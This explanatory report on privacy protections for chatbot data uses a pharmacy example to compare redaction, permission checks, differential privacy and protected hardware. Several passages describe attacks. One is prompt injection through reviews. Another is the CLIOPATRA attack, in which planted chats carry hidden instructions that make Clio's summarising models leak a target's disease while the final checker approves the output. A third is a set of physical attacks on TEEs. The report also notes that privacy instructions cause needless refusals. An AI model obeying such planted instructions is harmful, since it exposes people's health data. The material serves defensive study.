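Redaction removes whatever looks personal from a prompt, whereas data minimisation starts with what the task requires. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) estimated how much personal detail was needed in 315 real chatbot messages, each containing at least three kinds. Software could delete each detail, such as a name, place or occupation, make it vaguer or keep it. It began with the most heavily stripped version of a message and restored details until another model judged the answer as good as the answer to the original message.

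GPT-5 needed only 5.7% of the details unchanged. Another 8.6% could be made vaguer, and the remaining 85.7% could be deleted. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed 69.7% unchanged. The software replaced each deleted detail with a placeholder and restored the detail afterwards, so GPT-5 could write a letter for somebody without receiving their name.

This is a best case, because the search needs the answer to the full prompt for comparison. A live system would have to decide what to remove before sending anything. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to make that decision directly, the models usually kept too much, often making a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it.

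The pharmacy has an advantage over a chatbot user because it builds its own prompts. It could take a few hundred invented questions about medicines, remove one line of the customer's record at a time and have a pharmacist compare the answers. If the customer's name and clicks make no difference to the answers, the pharmacy can leave them out of all prompts of this kind.

### Labels, small models and split processing

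The shop can also send labels in place of raw events. To write a reminder email, a model may need "left at the delivery page" but not the six pages Nadine opened before that. A program can produce this label without a language model. The Japanese bank's system goes further by having the model label types of transaction instead of customers, which reduced accuracy only slightly in the test on Amazon purchases. However, a label can be more sensitive than the events behind it. The incorrect label "Probable condition: type 2 diabetes" is shorter than the list of Nadine's clicks but worse for her.

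Running a small model on the customer's device or the shop's own server keeps the text away from an outside provider. A smaller model can be less accurate, as with Capital One's, which had a 7% loss in labelling quality. The shop can still profile customers if the device sends it the label, and a model on the shop's server leaves the shop's own logs exposed.

Split processing uses a local model to remove personal details from the prompt and a larger remote model to answer it. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes software that replaces names and numbers with realistic substitutes, then restores the originals in the reply. In its developers' test of 1,124 queries, none of the labelled personal details reached the remote model. *Redakto* (2026) describes another redaction tool and reports that, in most cases, texts were about as useful after redaction as before.

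Protection depends on the local detector, since whatever it misses leaves the device. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution with Small Language Models* (2026), the detector found only 63% of the personal details in a set of 100 artificial examples. Small models may also redact less well, since Llama 3.1 8B left more people identifiable in the redaction table than GPT-4.1 did with the same prompt. Nadine's question about metformin still has to reach the remote model.

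### Permission checks outside the model

A permission check in ordinary software stops a chatbot from retrieving the wrong customer's records, which redacting the prompt does not do. When a customer signs in, the shop's server knows her account number and adds it to every database search the chatbot makes, so the search can return only her records. The model does not choose the number, and nothing a customer types can change it.

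In the experiment with two customers who shared a name and postcode, a similar check that required a matching street kept agents out of the wrong account. However, a thief who signed in with Nadine's password would pass a permission check. The check also depends on correct records. *Permit* (2026) warns that information can still leak if the software misclassifies a document, or if the model combines permitted facts to infer a forbidden one. A note about the illness of Nadine's father would pass the check because it is in her account.

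*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can enforce permissions themselves. Each model received a question, a database description, and rules about which tables and columns the person asking could use. It had to write a database query or refuse. The table gives the share of forbidden requests that each system refused when the prompt contained no worked examples.

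| Model | Rules in the prompt, Spider databases | Second model checks, Spider | Rules in the prompt, BIRD databases | Second model checks, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 86% | 76% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 92% | 87% | 94% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 88% | 83% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 84% | 61% | 87% |

The second model usually helped, but it still let through between 5 and 16% of forbidden requests. It helped less consistently when the prompts included worked examples. The models tested were small or older, and current ones would probably do better. The researchers determined the correct answers with a simple program that compared the tables and columns each question required with the permitted ones. A shop can have its database make the same comparison before running a query, so that access doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

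### Why an instruction to keep secrets is weaker

An instruction such as "never reveal other customers' data" is only text in the prompt, so an attacker's text can override it, and its effect can vary between runs. The data also remains in the prompt, where a single failure reveals it, whereas a permission check keeps it out of the prompt.

Wen and Li found that an instruction not to identify people lowered the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any of their methods for cleaning the text achieved. Two set-ups stopped naming people completely, but Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people than before. In 37% of the runs that withheld the name, the agent had already found it online. In 58% of them, the answer still described the person in detail, for example by occupation and employer. A company that checked only for names in the answers would miss both problems,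 and its logs could also contain the names.

Privacy instructions can also make a model less useful. Ko and colleagues asked agents to find a particular customer in an anonymous table. A privacy instruction cut Claude 4.5's success rate from 98% to 3%, but it also lowered the model's task-completion score from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5's task-completion score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that access and privacy controls on retrieval commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. Permission checks should cause little such loss when a customer asks about her own order, because the answer does not depend on anyone else's records.

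### Separating untrusted text and deleting logs

A permission check limits which records an agent can read, but a prompt injection can still make the agent misuse those records. A shop can reduce this risk by splitting the work between two models. The first reads product reviews and web forms, has no tools, and can output only an item from a fixed list, such as "complaint about delivery". The second can look up orders but receives only that item. An instruction hidden in a review can make the first model choose the wrong item, but the text of the instruction never reaches the second model. The shop loses any detail that the list does not cover.

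This design does not suit Nadine's chat, because the model has to read her message to help her. The shop has to limit the chatbot's tools instead. The chatbot could read her orders but not send data to outside addresses, and the shop's software could ask her to confirm any change before it takes effect.

Deleting logs sooner limits what an intruder can take. If a shop with steady traffic keeps chats for 30 days instead of two years, an intruder who copies the whole database once gets about 4% as many chats. This helps less against an intruder who stays for months and copies new chats every day. Short retention also makes it harder to investigate complaints and break-ins, so the shop might set a short retention period for the text of chats and a longer one for records of which accounts the agent opened.

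### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Exposure it reduces | Exposure it leaves | Cost in delay or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacting names and numbers | Direct identifiers sent to a provider or stored in logs | Health details, unusual wording, and combinations of facts that identify someone | Little delay for simple tools; false alarms can remove doses and other useful numbers |
| Rewriting against inference | Identification and guesses about the traits it targets | Traits missing from the list, and lucky guesses | Several model calls; a quarter to a third of useful content lost in one test |
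| Minimising the prompt | Everything the task does not need | Whatever the task does need, such as the name of a medicine | Testing in advance; smaller models need more detail |
| Sending labels in place of events | Clicks, times and customers' own words | The label itself, which may be sensitive or wrong | Little delay; loses detail |
| Running a small local model | Text sent to an outside provider | Profiling by the shop, and its own logs | Often less accurate; speed depends on the device |
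| Splitting local and remote work | Details that the local model recognises | Details that it misses, and the question itself | An extra step before and after each answer |
| Instructing the model to keep secrets | Some disclosures in the final answer | Data already in the prompt, the search results or the logs | Almost no delay; can cause needless refusals |
| Restricting records to the signed-in customer | Other customers' records | Stolen accounts, and facts about relatives in her own record | A short check; no searches across customers |
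| Separating untrusted text from tools | Hidden instructions that would misuse customer records | Wrong categories, and instructions typed directly into a chat | An extra model call; loses detail |
| Deleting logs early | Old conversations in a breach | Recent conversations, and copies held elsewhere | No delay; less evidence for investigations |

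## Differential privacy, encryption and protected hardware

Redaction and rewriting make a text less revealing, but a stronger attacker may extract more from it than the testers did. Differential privacy is mathematically proven to hold against every attacker, whatever else the attacker knows, but it suits only results about groups of people. Encryption and protected hardware instead limit who can read Nadine Roth's data while a computer is processing it.

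### What epsilon means

A differentially private program adds random noise to its results, so that each result would be almost as likely if any one record had been missing. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A program M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

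Pr stands for probability, and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions to that limit, such as one in a million. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, one record can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely.

Suppose the pharmacy counts the customers who looked at glucose meters. One customer changes the count by at most one, so the pharmacy can add noise whose average size is 1/ε. The published count is off by 10 on average when ε is 0.1, and by 1 when ε is 1.

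Epsilon also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the count includes Nadine. The table shows the highest confidence they could reach after seeing the published number, if δ is zero.

| Epsilon | Largest change in the probability of a result | Highest justified belief that Nadine is included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
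| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 72 | About 2 × 10³¹ times | Practically 100% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn far less, but the proof doesn't guarantee that when epsilon is large.

### A noisy count every hour

Suppose the pharmacy publishes the number of active customer accounts every hour for 30 days, producing 720 counts, each with an epsilon of 0.1. Nadine's one visit affects only one count, so her visit has the full protection of an epsilon of 0.1.

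Another customer has the pharmacy's app on a phone that checks for messages every hour, and so may appear in all 720 counts. Epsilons add up when several results depend on the same person, so 720 counts with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 72. More refined accounting lowers the total to about 18 if the pharmacy accepts a δ of one in a million, but that still allows the customer's data to change the probability of a given set of results by a factor of almost 50 million.

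The protection fails because the noise averages out. An attacker who knows how many other accounts were active can subtract that number from each count and average the results. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 in one count, but about 0.5 in the average of 720 counts. The customer's presence adds 1 to every count, so it starts to become detectable.

The pharmacy can fix this by limiting how often it counts each person. The customer's total epsilon is 0.1 if it counts each account once in the 30 days, or 3 if it counts each account once a day. Either way, the published figures no longer show how many people are active each hour, which is what the pharmacy wanted to know.

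Running totals cause a related problem. Suppose the pharmacy instead publishes the number of chats since the start of the month and updates it every hour. A chat in the first hour is counted in all 720 totals. To protect that chat at an epsilon of 0.1, the pharmacy would have to divide the 0.1 among the 720 totals, and each total would be off by 7,200 on average.

The tree method avoids most of this noise. The pharmacy adds noise to the chat count for each block of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 hours. It then builds each running total from the fewest possible blocks. The total after 13 hours, for example, combines blocks of eight, four and one hours. Each chat falls into at most ten blocks, so each block gets an epsilon of 0.01 and noise of 100 on average. No total needs more than nine blocks, and the noise in them partly cancels out. The standard deviation of the error is therefore at most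 about 424.

For one month, the pharmacy could do about as well by publishing hourly counts and adding them up, which gives an error of about 379 by the end. The tree method is more accurate over longer periods, because doubling the period adds only one more block length. After five years, the error would be about 2,960 for the summed hourly counts and at most about 880 for the tree.

The tree method protects each chat separately, so a customer who chats every hour still has a total epsilon of 72. The pharmacy would also have to limit how many chats it counts per customer.

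### Private training and invented customers

Differential privacy can also limit what a model memorises from the chats used to fine-tune it. Private training limits how far any one example can move the model's weights, then adds noise to the combined adjustment from each small batch. Saha and Sinha (2025), in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, note that the method takes a lot of computing power and can make the model perform worse.

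The pharmacy has to decide whether to protect each chat or each customer. If it protects each chat with an epsilon of 1, a customer with 20 chats in the training data has a total epsilon of 20. Protecting each customer requires limiting the combined influence of all their chats, and usually adding more noise for the same epsilon.

A model trained with differential privacy can also generate synthetic records of invented customers. The pharmacy's developers could use these to test new software without looking at real customers' accounts. The privacy guarantee covers the synthetic records too, because further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken its guarantee. Records from an ordinary model have no such guarantee and may repeat real customers' details. The noise added during training tends to hide rare patterns, so synthetic records would be a poor test of how the software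 handles customers with unusual illnesses.

Differentially private training does little against attribute inference. Many people who buy glucose test strips have diabetes or live with someone who does. A model can learn this pattern without depending on any one customer's record, and the shop can then apply it to Nadine's purchases.

### Why the method cannot hide Nadine's question from the chatbot

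The chatbot's answer has to depend on what Nadine asked, and differential privacy limits that dependence. Suppose the chatbot gives her the right advice about metformin and her syrup 90% of the time. If her message were protected with an epsilon of 0.1, the chatbot would have to give the same advice at least 81% of the time to a customer who had asked about delivery. A much larger epsilon would permit a useful answer, but only by allowing the answer to reveal what she asked.

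Some methods protect only selected parts of a prompt. One of them, DP-Fusion, limits how much marked words can influence the output (cited in Razeghi, 2026, *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*). The pharmacy could mark Nadine's name, because the answer doesn't need it, but marking "metformin" would make the answer useless. The model still receives any marked words.

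### Clio and an attack on it

Differential privacy suits reports across many conversations much better than it suits live answers, because a manager who wants to know what customers asked about last month does not need any one customer's chat. However, the best-known system for producing such reports does not use differential privacy.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies the use of its chatbot Claude. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries by their embeddings and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information.

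Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial chats in the right category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. But Tamkin and colleagues offered no formal privacy guarantee, which they considered difficult to apply to such detailed text.

The design is vulnerable because an outsider can write some of the conversations. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, which they ran on 1,000 real chats and one artificial medical chat at a time. The artificial chat was the target. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. Clio discards small groups, so when the minimum was 50 chats, the attacker submitted 49 similar ones, just enough for the group to survive if the target's chat joined it. The attacker also hid instructions in these chats for the summarising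 models to reveal the disease.

With Claude models, the best version of the attack identified the disease for 39% of 100 targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. A more cautious version named a disease only when it appeared in a matching description. It gave an answer for 17% of targets and was always right.

The attack worked less often on larger collections. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, it succeeded for only 2% of targets, though its answers were still always right. More worryingly, the final privacy check approved all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, across four families of models, often on the grounds that they contained no names or addresses.

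Annamalai and colleagues did not attack Anthropic's live system. An attacker would also have to see the finished descriptions, which a shop might share only with its own staff. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and limits on access.

Outside researchers have since gained access to the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that three outside groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations in 2026. They received only grouped results, and Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, who plants conversations before reading the results. The objection is fair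 because such a person could both write to the system and see its output.

### Urania and its successors

Google's Urania adds noise at each step where the data influences the report. It groups conversations with a differentially private method and discards groups whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model describes each group using only the most frequent keywords. A hidden instruction in a conversation can therefore change at most five keyword choices, and it never reaches the model that writes the description.

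Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many topics from a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's report. The total epsilon in the table includes 1 for the group sizes and 1 for creating the keyword list.

| Epsilon for grouping | Epsilon for keywords | Total epsilon | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% |
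| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest noisy setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues call the strictest setting "high privacy", but its total epsilon of 5 could still raise an attacker's belief from 50% to 99.3%. This version of Urania therefore lost most of the detail before it reached an epsilon low enough for a strong formal guarantee.

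A weak differential privacy guarantee can still help against a particular attack. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a version of Urania set up to favour the attacker. With Claude models, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time at an epsilon of 25 and 65% at an epsilon of 50, compared with 100% for Clio.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a later method from Google researchers, loses less detail and does not use embeddings. A model chooses keywords for each text, then software adds noise to the keywords' frequencies and keeps the common ones. A model then proposes topics from those keywords and sorts the texts into them. When epsilon is small, the software keeps fewer keywords, so the topics become broader, whereas Urania's groups become partly random.

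Calliope and Urania were both tested with epsilons of 0.1, 1 and 10 on six collections of texts, including about 13,000 questions from bank customers. A judging model could more easily tell which topic a text belonged to from Calliope's descriptions than from Urania's. Calliope costs more because a model has to process each text several times. On a collection of over a million short requests, it cost about $175, compared with about $40 for Urania.

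Google has also used Urania on its own customers' data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini. The total epsilon was at most 0.04, far stricter than in the earlier test. The report still describes hundreds of groups, such as product photos of shoes and designs for restaurant menus, but the noise prevented precise comparisons on some measures, such as how many words people used.

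The size of the collection helps explain how this was possible, because the noise for a given epsilon does not grow with the number of conversations. At an epsilon of 0.04, a single released count is off by 25 on average, which hardly matters for a topic with 10,000 conversations but makes a count of 50 unreliable. A small pharmacy would therefore have to accept vaguer reports or a weaker privacy guarantee than Google.

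The privacy-loss limit of 0.04 applies to a single conversation, so the total for someone with 50 conversations in the data could be 2. Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, protects all of a person's conversations together by capping their combined contribution. It starts with a fixed list of subjects, measures how much each person's texts concern each subject, and adds noise to the totals. A language model writes the report from these noisy totals alone, and a program checks that the report does not contradict them.

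In tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews that protected all of each reviewer's reviews together, the better versions kept nearly all the weight of the ten main subjects. Razeghi also tested the system on complaints to an American consumer regulator, but could protect only individual complaints because the records did not show which complaints came from the same person. Because the list is fixed, the report will not name a fault that is missing from it, even if customers start complaining about that fault.

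None of this solves the problem of live data. Liu et al. and Cohen et al. both leave continuous streams of conversations to future work. If the pharmacy produced a new report every hour, the epsilons would add up as they did for the hourly counts. A monthly report with a fixed total epsilon is easier to protect, but it still counts as anonymous under the GDPR only if nobody could realistically identify a person from it.

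### Processors that their operator cannot read

Differential privacy protects Nadine from the people who read a report, but the company that produces the report still has her chat. A trusted execution environment is meant to hide the chat from the company running the computer as well. It is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory with keys that company cannot obtain.

Before sending data, a customer's device or a shop's server has to know that it is dealing with a genuine protected environment. Remote attestation provides this proof:

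1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The sender checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
4. If both are correct, the sender encrypts the data so that only this environment can read it.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the servers' software in a public log, and the phone sends its request only to servers it can verify are running software from that log. Apple promises that the servers keep nothing after answering. Google similarly promises that only approved software can run on the protected machines behind its Private AI Compute service, that administrators cannot access it, and that the machines are hardened against physical theft of data. Both services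 run the companies' own features, so the pharmacy would have to rent protected hardware from a cloud provider and run a model on it.

Protected hardware would stop the cloud provider's staff from reading Nadine's question, but the pharmacy could still receive the answer and add a diabetes label to her profile. Attestation proves which program is running but doesn't show that it is harmless, so the proof would be just as valid if the approved software stored every chat for marketing.

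Google has combined protected hardware with differential privacy. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses protected environments on AMD and Intel processors. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes an earlier use of the same approach, in which a central service releases the decryption key only to permitted steps running in a properly configured environment.

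In the newer system, a language model reads the decrypted text inside the environment, and only noisy totals leave it. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* reports that Google uses this system to study its Recorder app, with a privacy guarantee for each user rather than each recording. Google has published the code so that outsiders can check it. This addresses a gap in Urania, which assumes that readers can trust the company holding the conversations.

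### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on protected hardware, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. The board for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000.

The attacks work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text. Someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can forge proof that an unprotected environment is secure, and the sender will encrypt its data for the wrong machine.

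Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access. This is reasonable for customers who mainly fear internet hackers, who can't install a circuit board in a guarded data centre. It is less satisfactory for those who bought the protection to avoid trusting the cloud provider, whose employees can open the machines.

TEE.fail worked against the same AMD and Intel technologies that Google's joint system uses. An insider who broke into the protected environment could read the individual recordings, while people who saw only the noisy totals would still learn little about any one user. Google's physical hardening may prevent such a break-in, but customers cannot inspect it. None of the three attacks targeted Apple's servers, which use different processors, so they provide no evidence about whether Private Cloud Compute is secure.

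### Federated learning and computing on encrypted data

In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model's weights to a central server, which combines the changes from many devices. These changes can still reveal something about the data, so developers often add differential privacy. Google Research's *Parfait* reports that Google trained models for its Gboard keyboard this way.

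Federated learning helps most when the data starts out on separate devices. The pharmacy's event stream is already on its own servers, so leaving the data there would give Nadine no extra protection. But several pharmacies could use federated learning to train a shared chatbot without giving each other their customers' chats.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A pharmacy could encrypt a customer's question, have a provider run the model on the encrypted text, and then decrypt the answer. The provider would never see the question or the answer, and the protection would depend on the mathematics of the encryption instead of a processor's resistance to tampering.

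Homomorphic encryption is too slow for a live chat. Language models perform billions of calculations for each token, and the encryption makes each one far slower. Cachemir, a research system from 2026, takes up to 100 seconds on a graphics card to produce one token with Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards. A reply of 50 tokens could take more than an hour. Homomorphic encryption is more practical for short calculations, such as adding up encrypted sales figures from several shops.
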